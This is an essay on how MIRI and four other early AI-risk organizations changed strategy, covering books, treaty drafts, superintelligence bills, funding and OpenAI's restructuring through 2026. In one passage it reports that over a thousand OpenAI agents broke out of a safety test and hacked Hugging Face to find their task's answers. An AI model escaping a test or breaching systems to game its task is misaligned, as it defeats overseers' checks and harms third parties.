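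The most prominent reply objected to the argument itself. The commenter put the chance of extinction below 20% and complained that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field on the basis of analogies, without making new predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe. Another reader answered that people can forecast the climate of 2100 without being able to forecast the weather in two months. A third pointed out that climate scientists also make forecasts for 2040, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then. This last point is a good one, because a theory of how AI kills everyone should predict some of the steps along the way, even if it can't predict them all.

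MIRI did more work on the dissenter's proposals than its ranking of priorities suggests. In 2024 it set up a technical governance team, at first only Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, to research how regulation of advanced AI could work. According to Stewart, the team would look for weaknesses in companies' safety policies, propose better standards and answer requests for comment from governments and the United Nations. It later studied whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI, and helped draft a treaty.

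MIRI spent much of 2024 hiring. When Roko, a forum user, asked that year what MIRI had actually been doing, a member of its communications team said that changing strategy had taken up much of the time. MIRI's status as a charity also restricted what it could do in Washington.

### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They want governments to prevent this by stopping the race to build one.

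The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers, who had little else in common, included Bengio, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, actor Whoopi Goldberg and former Trump chief strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI (2025) acknowledged that reviewers were often polarized, with some calling the book essential and others dismissing it.

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* called the book the scariest of the year and said the only important question for a reviewer was whether its central claim is correct. The title of Kraus's (2025) review for the legal site Lawfare gives a more guarded verdict: *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. If the questions are unsettled, the certainty in the book's title would be unjustified, but a halt could still be justified, because people don't need to be certain of a disaster to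 avoid risking one.

MIRI judged the book by its effect on politics and not by its sales, which never covered the cost of producing and promoting it. Members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking, and MIRI found its conversations with policymakers much more productive than a year before. Both reports come from a fundraising appeal, where an organization has every reason to include them. There is also a public sign of the book's reach. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post for the book's first anniversary, recall. (So8res is Soares's username.)

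The governance team released a draft treaty with the book and then developed the treaty into a fuller draft agreement. In late 2025 Bourgon was invited to testify to a Canadian parliamentary committee, and Aaron Scher of the governance team was invited to speak to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how countries could verify an agreement on AI.

### Paying for the new strategy

MIRI took a financial risk when it shifted from alignment research to advocacy. At the end of 2024 it had $16 million in reserve, but it did not know how many of the donors who had funded its research would also fund advocacy.

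A year later, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to have spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, of which $3.2 million was for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. It wanted to raise $6 million to cover two years' spending. It raised $3.4 million, of which $1.8 million came from small donors and $1.6 million was matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That should have left it with about $13.4 million, enough for twenty months at the planned rate, so the shortfall was not an emergency. But it makes it hard to argue that MIRI turned to advocacy to attract donations.

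In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel. It also published a memo that collects statements from the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in favour of international coordination on AI. The memo addresses one of the most common objections to a halt, that China would never join, though a government's general statements are weak evidence of what it would sign.

In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. rcc (2026) pointed out in *rcc's Shortform* that neither the film nor its website defines superintelligence, and that the film does not explain why superintelligence would kill anyone. Another reader thought the film was fine, since many people already distrust AI companies. The film may persuade those people, but it is very different from the 2024 strategy,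 which depended on people understanding the argument.

### Whether any government has moved towards a halt

In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that American voters wanted AI to be regulated. This gave MIRI's message a better chance, though wanting regulation is not the same as wanting a halt. Political action committees for AI safety had also become a major source of campaign funding before the November midterm elections. Leading the Future, which had started with over $100 million to oppose AI regulation, reported no new donations in the previous quarter.

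Some politicians now proposed what MIRI wanted. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill's official summary, by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists these measures:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for people who break it and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
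- a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules
- a national policy of seeking international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere

The definition is very broad, covering any system that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. Under this definition, the ban could apply to a product already on sale.

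In September, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of parliament, introduced a British bill that would also ban superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support. The American bill also came from legislators, not the administration, and Axios could not tell how much support it would get.

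The two governments have chosen milder measures. On 29 September President Trump published a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence" with six American companies. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

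In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have board committees review compliance by the end of January, according to The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The accord leaves unclear what happens to a company that misses these deadlines. The companies also promised to publish their plans for stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. These controls might be useful, and some could later form part of an off switch, but none limits how powerful the next model can be.

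Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, used stronger language. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He proposed an international compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, which companies could sign while continuing to train larger models.

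So neither government has moved towards a halt, almost three years after MIRI announced its strategy. The dissenter's forecast of little regulation within three years has been largely accurate so far. This doesn't refute MIRI, which had said its plan would probably fail, and legislators in two countries have written bans into bills. But Yudkowsky's fear that governments would respond to the danger by racing looks at least as well founded as the hope that replaced it.

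### How much of the change MIRI can claim

Events drove much of the political interest in 2026. Sanders cited AI companies' own admissions that they were losing control of the technology, as well as an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a safety test and hacked into Hugging Face to look up the answers to their task. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger two months before his shares would have vested, and his resignation post had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a later post, MIRI attributed the new global conversation to Coxon's resignation, the rogue AI incidents, and calls for a possible slowdown from AI company heads and over a thousand employees.

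Bourgon had written in 2024 that even if politicians were not yet receptive, it was worth doing the groundwork in case a serious but survivable AI disaster alarmed them. That is roughly what happened, and by then a draft treaty and a well-known book already existed. MIRI's work still probably helped people interpret the incidents, but there is no good way to tell how different the response would have been without it.

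### What had changed since Hibbard

In 2003, Hibbard urged the Institute to support a public movement for regulation. Yudkowsky rejected the proposal largely because he expected a small team to build the AI and thought officials could not judge a design.

By 2023 MIRI's own alternative had failed, and the Institute no longer believed that anyone would solve alignment before somebody built AGI. The builders were also large companies with enormous data centres, as Hibbard had predicted. A treaty can limit data centres and their chips much more easily than it can limit a few programmers with a clever seed AI, and a halt does not require officials to tell a safe design from a dangerous one. Bourgon still called the difficulty of enforcing an agreement obvious. He said MIRI had changed its mind because it had lost hope in technical solutions and because of the public's response, which had made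 the politics look slightly better.

MIRI now also goes further than its old critic by supporting a ban, which the critic thought was technically impossible. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that Congress could not understand how little it knew, but MIRI's strategy now depends on members of Congress understanding an argument that many AI researchers reject.

The new audience explains MIRI's decision better than the change of chief executive does, since Soares and Yudkowsky stayed and supported the decision. That audience's response was a legitimate reason to try advocacy, but MIRI did not say how much progress, by what date, would show that the attempt was working. It did not propose hiring someone to measure which messages are effective until its plans for 2026, when more than two of the nine years in its researchers' median estimate had passed.

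## How four other early organizations changed course

People at GiveWell, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI knew MIRI's main arguments, and all four came to treat AGI as dangerous, but they responded in very different ways. GiveWell's offshoot, Open Philanthropy, paid for research, and the Future of Humanity Institute carried it out. The Future of Life Institute eventually called for a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI set out to build AGI and produced ChatGPT.

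### GiveWell and Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky first heard about the danger from AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In 2016 he explained how his views had changed since then, briefly on a blog and at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. From the start he had found the idea fascinating and accepted that a very powerful AI need not share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's argument, so he looked at what experts thought. Hardly any had endorsed it, and he concluded that they must have strong objections they weren't bothering to state.

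By 2012 he thought the objection was that an AGI could be a tool instead of an agent. MIRI's supporters could not explain to his satisfaction why an AGI would be an agent, while friends of his in technical fields found the idea of a tool natural. This objection became a large part of his public criticism that year. His doubts rested on a guess about what AI researchers privately believed, and over the next three years he learned that the guess was wrong.

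Karnofsky gives the most weight to experts' views. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and heard about their colleagues. Most of these researchers were not interested in MIRI's questions or were afraid of looking unserious, but they didn't seem to have particular reasons for dismissing the danger. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI that surpasses people. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made MIRI's case more clearly and carefully, but he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky did not find the critics convincing, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 settled the matter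 for him.

The reasoning is sound, and some invented numbers show how strong it could be. Suppose Karnofsky had started out 70% sure that experts had a good hidden objection. If they did, a bestseller on the subject would probably have brought it out, so the chance of hearing nothing convincing might be 10%. If they had none, it might be 90%. After hearing nothing convincing, he should put the chance of a hidden objection at

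(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 21%.

This evidence is about the experts and only indirectly about AI. It removed Karnofsky's main reason for setting MIRI's argument aside, so he had to judge the argument himself, which he had once thought he couldn't do. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) deals with this by concluding that no academic field has the relevant expertise. In the longer account, he adds that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

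New arguments mattered less, but some of them were directly about AI. Karnofsky came to think that an agent might be easier to build than a tool because of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. He had also assumed that people would be able to follow a tool's reasoning, but neural networks were very hard to inspect. He had recognized both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

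Karnofsky also changed his mind about reasoning without trial and error. He used to distrust any plan that nobody could try out, adjust and try again, but reading history persuaded him that some people had made a lot of progress by reasoning alone. His favourite example was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used simple logic to reach views that his contemporaries found repugnant, such as that homosexual acts should not be a crime. Karnofsky considered the objection that people remember the reasoners who turned out to be right. He thought there were too many successes for this to explain them all, though that is hard to check by reading about famous people.

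Personal contact is the hardest influence to separate from the others. Karnofsky shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and had many friends among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy quotes him as calling his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He may be right, but people are poor judges of how much their friends influence them. He also said that as he came to think better of effective altruists, he became more willing to believe their arguments were well thought out. His move to San Francisco also gave him his first evidence about AI researchers, so where he lived affected which experts he heard from.

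The decision took about two years. Open Philanthropy began looking into AI risk in January 2014 and paused when it learned of the Puerto Rico conference. By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the danger was real but wondered whether the cause still needed Open Philanthropy's money, since the same events might have convinced other donors. During that year Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's first research grants and hired Dewey to survey the field. Karnofsky also came to expect very powerful AI sooner, and in 2016 he called the field an outstanding opportunity for donors. Open Philanthropy later funded MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2017 it promised OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. He left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and the organization has since become Coefficient Giving.

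Of the changes of mind in this history, Karnofsky's comes closest to having a test set in advance. In his 2012 post, he had said that better endorsements could change his view of MIRI. Russell's agreement was close to that, although he agreed about the problem and did not endorse MIRI itself. Open Philanthropy gave money away, so a need to raise funds can't explain the change. MIRI had made the case years earlier, but the reaction to Bostrom's version of it was new. MIRI had also become better run, which removed some of Karnofsky's other complaints. He wrote that he would not necessarily call people unreasonable if they still held his old views.

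### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 as a three-year project. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there almost from the beginning, wrote its history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), when it closed. He reports that its first major project was a study funded by the European Union on the ethics of improving human abilities. The institute had three paid researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Its 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where Yudkowsky spoke, covered AI as one danger among several.

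The institute's turn to AI began in 2009, when Bostrom started writing a book about threats to humanity's survival in general. The chapter on AI kept growing and eventually became *Superintelligence*. By 2010 the institute's researchers had also concluded that human enhancement would probably matter much less in the coming years than AI or global catastrophes. They held their first conference specifically on AI in January 2011, with a talk by Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind, and hired two AI safety researchers over the next two years.

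So the institute changed course while most mainstream thinkers did not see AI as moving fast, before the deep learning breakthroughs that began in 2012. Bostrom had studied the problem in detail and decided it was larger than he had thought. This is a legitimate reason to change a research programme, but outsiders could not properly examine his reasoning until the book came out in 2014.

The institute moved into governance because of a further argument, about competition. When several teams are racing to build a powerful AI, each can go faster by taking less care, and the winner gets nearly everything, even a team that would prefer to be careful has a reason to hurry. A solution to the technical problem may then go unused because it takes time to apply. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race. In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined the institute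 to set up a programme on AI governance, which grew into its largest team. Hibbard had made a similar case to the Singularity Institute in 2003, but by 2017 large companies were visibly competing to build advanced AI.

The institute did not settle on one view of what such an AI would be like. In 2019 its researcher Eric Drexler published a long report arguing that people would often have little need for an AI with goals of its own, because a collection of specialized AI services could do most of the work. Karnofsky had given up a similar argument about tools partly because no AI researcher seemed to be making it, which was only weak evidence that the argument was bad.

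The institute turned to AI before it received its largest grants, so the money did not cause the change. Until 2016, about 60% of its funding came from a school for interdisciplinary research at Oxford, 20% from an insurance company and 20% from private donors. After Bostrom's bestseller, the institute's researchers received $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, which was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. If anything, the early shortage of money delayed the work on AI by tying researchers to other projects.

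The institute never got to spend much of its largest grant. It belonged to the philosophy faculty, which had little capacity for hiring and froze the institute's recruitment and fundraising in 2020. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules and became an independent organization. Other researchers also left the institute, whose staff had peaked at about 40. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

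Sandberg describes the institute's last years as "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant paid into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. Sandberg admits that the history is not unbiased, and a member of the faculty would probably tell it differently. But he also says that the institute didn't put enough effort into its relationship with the faculty, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions make it more likely that the conflict was about administration, as he says.

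The institute closed while governments and companies were paying more attention to its subject than ever before, and by his account failed research was not the reason. This suggests that an organization's survival is weak evidence of whether its ideas were right.

The institute's judgement about AI was also not independent of MIRI's. Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky wrote many of his essays, began in 2006 as a group blog connected with the institute, and staff of the two organizations met in 2012 to plan future work. The institute's rule was to work on topics where it could make the most difference and to hand a subject on once others had taken it up. This rule was sensible, but it left the researchers to decide when to move on, and they never said what finding would make them leave AI.

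### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has published three well-known appeals about AI, which differ in what they ask for and whom they address.

| Year | What it asked for | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | More research on making AI reliable and beneficial | AI researchers | No limit on building AI |
| 2023 | A pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused | At least six months |
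| 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence | No one in particular, though only governments could enforce it | Until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support |

In 2015 the institute was trying to involve AI researchers. Its first letter was so broad that Karnofsky did not read it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants. The institute did not object to people who wanted to build advanced AI, and when OpenAI launched that December, the institute posted the announcement on its website (Conn 2015, *OpenAI Announced*).

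By March 2023 OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The second letter, published about a week after GPT-4, said that laboratories were in an out-of-control race to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and argued that the time had come. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Musk, Bengio and Russell. Yudkowsky explained in his *TIME* article that he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

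No major laboratory paused. In the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), its president, Max Tegmark, and executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote that "the race toward AGI shows no signs of slowing" and that this made their mission more urgent. On 22 October 2025, the institute published a thirty-word statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support for going ahead. One scientist who signed it explained in Asia Times that, unlike the 2023 letter, the statement did not request a temporary pause.

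The first signatories had little else in common. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated March 2026, lists Hinton and Bengio alongside Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the entrepreneur Richard Branson and the actor Stephen Fry. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures early on, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total above 50,000.

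The companies' refusal to pause was new evidence that asking them to stop would not work, so an organization that still wanted them to stop had to turn to governments and voters. It is not evidence that governments will agree to a ban that looks permanent when companies would not accept a six-month pause. The larger demand may also have attracted more people simply because it was easier to understand. Superintelligence does not yet exist and few people outside the industry want it, whereas a pause would have affected products that companies were about to sell.

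The institute had partly committed itself in advance to its later appeal for a ban. The 2023 letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. But the institute had not said what would persuade it to ask for less.

Money probably did more to let the institute choose its own direction than to push it in one. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it coins worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so by 2023 it did not depend on Musk or on donations from the AI industry. The institute moved towards a ban in the same few years as MIRI, but Tallinn was one of its founders, so its judgment was not independent of MIRI's. The statement applies only to superintelligence, while MIRI also wants to stop the work that leads towards it.

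### OpenAI's first promises

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with the same fear. Elon Musk, one of its founders, considered AI perhaps the "biggest existential threat" to humanity (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2015). The founders wrote that it was equally hard to imagine how much human-level AI could help society and how much it could damage it. They chose to form a nonprofit so that they would not have to make money for anyone. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that the backers had promised $1 billion and that OpenAI was to make any advances public.

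OpenAI's founders set out to build a technology they considered dangerous. Emails that became public through a lawsuit Musk brought against OpenAI in 2024 show why. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. In the Singularity Institute's early years, Yudkowsky had given much the same reason for building a Friendly AI.

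The emails also show that the promise of openness was weaker than it sounded. Within a week of the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander had objected that if AI takes off quickly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps the least careful group. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, responded in an email to the other founders, agreeing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He wrote that people should share in the benefits of AI but did not need access to the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed with him.

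So the founders had accepted an argument against openness three weeks after promising it, and they kept quiet about this partly to attract staff. The change in policy became public in April 2018, when OpenAI warned in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. In February 2019 the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce spam and false news. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 it published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

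### The cost of computing

OpenAI said publicly that it took outside investment because computers were expensive. In March 2019 it wrote that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power, and that it had decided to expand much faster than planned. It expected to need billions of dollars over the next few years for computing, staff and supercomputers. Fortune (2019) pointed out that most of its competitors belonged to companies with their own data centres, so they did not have to pay market prices for computing. OpenAI did, and although its backers had promised $1 billion, the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations.

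The information was new and relevant. Researchers had learned from experience that larger training runs gave better results, and in 2018 OpenAI estimated that the computing used in the largest runs was doubling about every three and a half months. Corporations were becoming likely to own the most powerful AIs, as Hibbard had predicted. OpenAI's founders had hoped to avoid that outcome by starting a nonprofit.

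OpenAI needed money to stay among the leaders because of the cost of computing. In its charter, it argued that an organization worried about safety had to be one of them, because a group without the most advanced systems would have too little influence over how AGI affected society. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute now try to influence the same thing without building any AI. OpenAI has had more effect than either on how fast AI arrived, but it is too early to say which of the three has had the most success at making it safer.

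The emails also show a struggle over control that the public explanation left out. By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, while some of the other founders feared that this would give him sole control of AGI. He then proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. When he left the board in early 2018, OpenAI told the public that Tesla's growing interest in AI could give him a conflict of interest, which was true but incomplete. Losing its largest donor also made OpenAI's search for other money more urgent.

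The new company, OpenAI LP, was a compromise between a charity and a business. The nonprofit controlled it, and investors' returns were capped. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and more than $13 billion in all by 2025.

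### OpenAI's structure in 2026

The main test of the nonprofit's control came in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but in practice could not use it against the wishes of the staff and investors.

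Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had together led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, both left the following May. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* links their departures to warnings that OpenAI was putting growth ahead of safety. OpenAI then planned to separate the company completely from the nonprofit, but dropped that plan in May 2025 and completed a different restructuring in October.

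The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the company is a public benefit corporation, which has to consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the shares at the time of the change, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it can also veto the release of new models, although Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says it is unclear how effective the safeguards will be.

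When the structure took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. They are supposed to overrule the company if it puts profit ahead of safety, but they would often be overruling themselves. This overlap is a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim, in *Built to benefit everyone*, that the structure is the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

The restructuring also removed the limits on what investors can earn. Let *C* be the most that investors and staff could ever have received under the old limits, and *V* the total value that OpenAI eventually produces. Leaving aside the details of who was paid first, the nonprofit would once have received *V* − *C* when *V* was larger than *C*. With a 26% stake it receives 0.26 × *V*. The old terms were better for it whenever

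*V* − *C* > 0.26 × *V*, that is, *V* > *C* / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 × *C*.

The nonprofit is therefore better off if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and worse off if AGI creates as much wealth as the founders had in mind when they set the limits. In that case, its right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years would make up some of the difference.

Even so, the foundation's assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $167 billion at the end, almost all of it in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. This made it the largest American charity by assets. These figures come from a tax return obtained by *The New York Times* and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation made $41 million in grants that year, or about 0.025% of its year-end wealth, although it had held most of that wealth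 for only two months. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public, but had not decided when to do so (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

Musk argued in his lawsuit that OpenAI had betrayed its original mission. Altman and the other founders replied that he had known about their plans all along, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation because he had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on whether he was right about the mission. Musk said he would appeal.

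On paper, OpenAI had made the most striking advance commitment of the four organizations. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if another safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help. It suggested this might apply if, for example, the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify. Some of its safety researchers left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies have competed ever since.

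### The same fear and opposite decisions

Musk's career shows that believing AI is dangerous does little to determine what a person will do about it. In 2015 he funded AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute and co-founded OpenAI to build AGI. In 2023 he signed the letter asking AI labs to pause and started his own AI company. Open Philanthropy also spread its money widely, supporting MIRI's mathematics, the Future of Humanity Institute's research and OpenAI within about two years.

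The people involved agreed that AGI was possible and could be disastrous. They disagreed mainly about whether anyone could stop it and whether a careful builder would make it safer. OpenAI's original plan makes sense if nobody can stop AGI and careful builders do help. The plan looks much worse if governments can stop AGI, or if a careful builder mostly makes everyone else go faster. Better AI systems don't settle either question. After GPT-4, AGI seemed closer to people on every side, but the builders took this as a reason to stay ahead, while the Future of Life Institute took it as a reason to stop them.

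The organizations also affected the evidence the others were responding to. The Puerto Rico conference helped to persuade Karnofsky, and his funding then kept several of the other groups growing. OpenAI's products prompted the 2023 letter, which used GPT-4 to define which systems should be stopped. Altman wrote in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and soon afterward he made stopping it harder by adding another well-funded competitor.

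Social causes probably influenced which answers people found convincing. Philosophers at Oxford concluded that the problem needed more research, while engineers and investors in California concluded that it needed a new laboratory. Each group may have been right about where its skills were most useful, but the same pattern would appear if people tended to favour plans that gave them something to do. Karnofsky is a partial exception, because he had publicly argued against supporting this work and had to admit he had been wrong. MIRI is another, because its turn to advocacy meant giving up the work its staff knew best.

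MIRI once reasoned as Altman did, but changed course after its technical work failed. OpenAI's technical work has succeeded so well that no similar failure has pushed the company to reconsider, but success at building powerful AI is not evidence that that AI will be safe.

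## Money, deference and secrecy, and practices meant to counter them

In May 2021 MIRI announced two gifts of cryptocurrency worth about $20 million, including the largest single gift in its history. Five months earlier it had told supporters that its main project had largely failed and that it had no plan to replace it, so the donors can't have been paying for a new strategy.

Money, deference and secrecy can each change an organization's strategy, or keep it the same, without anyone learning anything new about AI. People defer to colleagues they admire, and they keep secrets that stop others from correcting them.

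### What money did

A donor can attach conditions to a gift, or staff can guess what donors would like and plan accordingly. Money can also let a failing plan continue, because nobody has to defend the plan to get paid. Timelines lists the gifts and fundraisers below. They are only part of MIRI's income, but they help show whether the money or the change of strategy came first.

| Year | Money | Strategy |
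|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Peter Thiel matches $100,000 in donations | First Singularity Summit, in May |
| 2009 | Theft of $118,803 | No change |
| 2010–11 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans match up to $125,000 | Research becomes the first priority in the plan of August 2011 |
| 2014 | Jed McCaleb gives cryptocurrency worth $500,000 | Mathematics, as since 2013 |
| 2017 | Fundraiser brings in $2.5 million | Confidential project, announced in April |
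| 2018 | Fundraiser brings in $951,817 | Secrecy policy, announced four days before the fundraiser |
| 2019 | Fundraiser brings in $601,120 | Same project, with more hiring planned |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy grants $7.7 million over two years | MIRI gives up on the project in December |
| 2021 | Two cryptocurrency gifts, about $20 million | No replacement plan |

Thiel's gift is the most likely case of money leading to a change in strategy. He matched donations over the winter of 2005–2006 and joined the Institute's advisers in February. His money may well have helped make possible the first Summit, which took place at Stanford three months later. But the Institute was looking for attention and investors before he arrived. Thiel and his foundation also kept supporting it until 2015, well after it had sold the Summit and turned to mathematics, which suggests that their support did not depend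 on the outreach.

The Institute was a small charity, and the theft equaled almost a quarter of its running costs in 2011. Timelines attributes the theft to a contractor in one entry and to two former employees in another. The theft changed who ran the office but does not seem to have changed the Institute's goals. Amy Willey Labenz, the intern who uncovered it, became chief compliance officer in December 2009 and chief operating officer in April 2010.

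From 2017 to 2019, MIRI's yearly fundraiser shrank by about three quarters. The number of donors rose from just over 300 in 2017 to 348 in 2018, so that year's drop came from smaller gifts. Vitalik Buterin had given $763,970 of the 2017 total, and his giving alone could account for up to half of the drop. MIRI listed several possible reasons for the poor result in 2019, including low cryptocurrency prices, a change in American tax law, and former donors who had left well-paid jobs to work on the problem themselves. It also mentioned its secrecy policy, which made the research hard for donors to evaluate.

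MIRI (2019) planned a budget of $6.8 million for 2020 and expected to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, rather than publishing more to satisfy its small donors. Larger funders made this possible. The Open Philanthropy grant of February 2020 was worth almost thirteen times what the fundraiser had just brought in, and a single committee set the amount, so that committee's confidence counted for far more than the doubts of a few hundred donors. But MIRI gave up on the project ten months later, with most of the second year's money still to come.

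The gifts of 2021 instead gave MIRI time. The larger one, $15.6 million from an anonymous donor, allowed it to spend up to $2.5 million a year through 2024 and the remainder, at least $5.6 million, from 2025. MIRI later wrote that it had not needed to raise money while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. This was useful, since a charity short of cash might have adopted the first plan that donors would pay for. But it also let MIRI go three years, until January 2024, without publishing a new strategy. In July 2022 it suspended its newsletter while it worked on one.

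Much of this income rose and fell with the price of cryptocurrency. MIRI's best years for large individual gifts were 2017 and 2021, when the coins its donors held rose sharply in price. A good or bad fundraising year was therefore weak evidence about the quality of the research, even for someone who trusted the donors' judgment.

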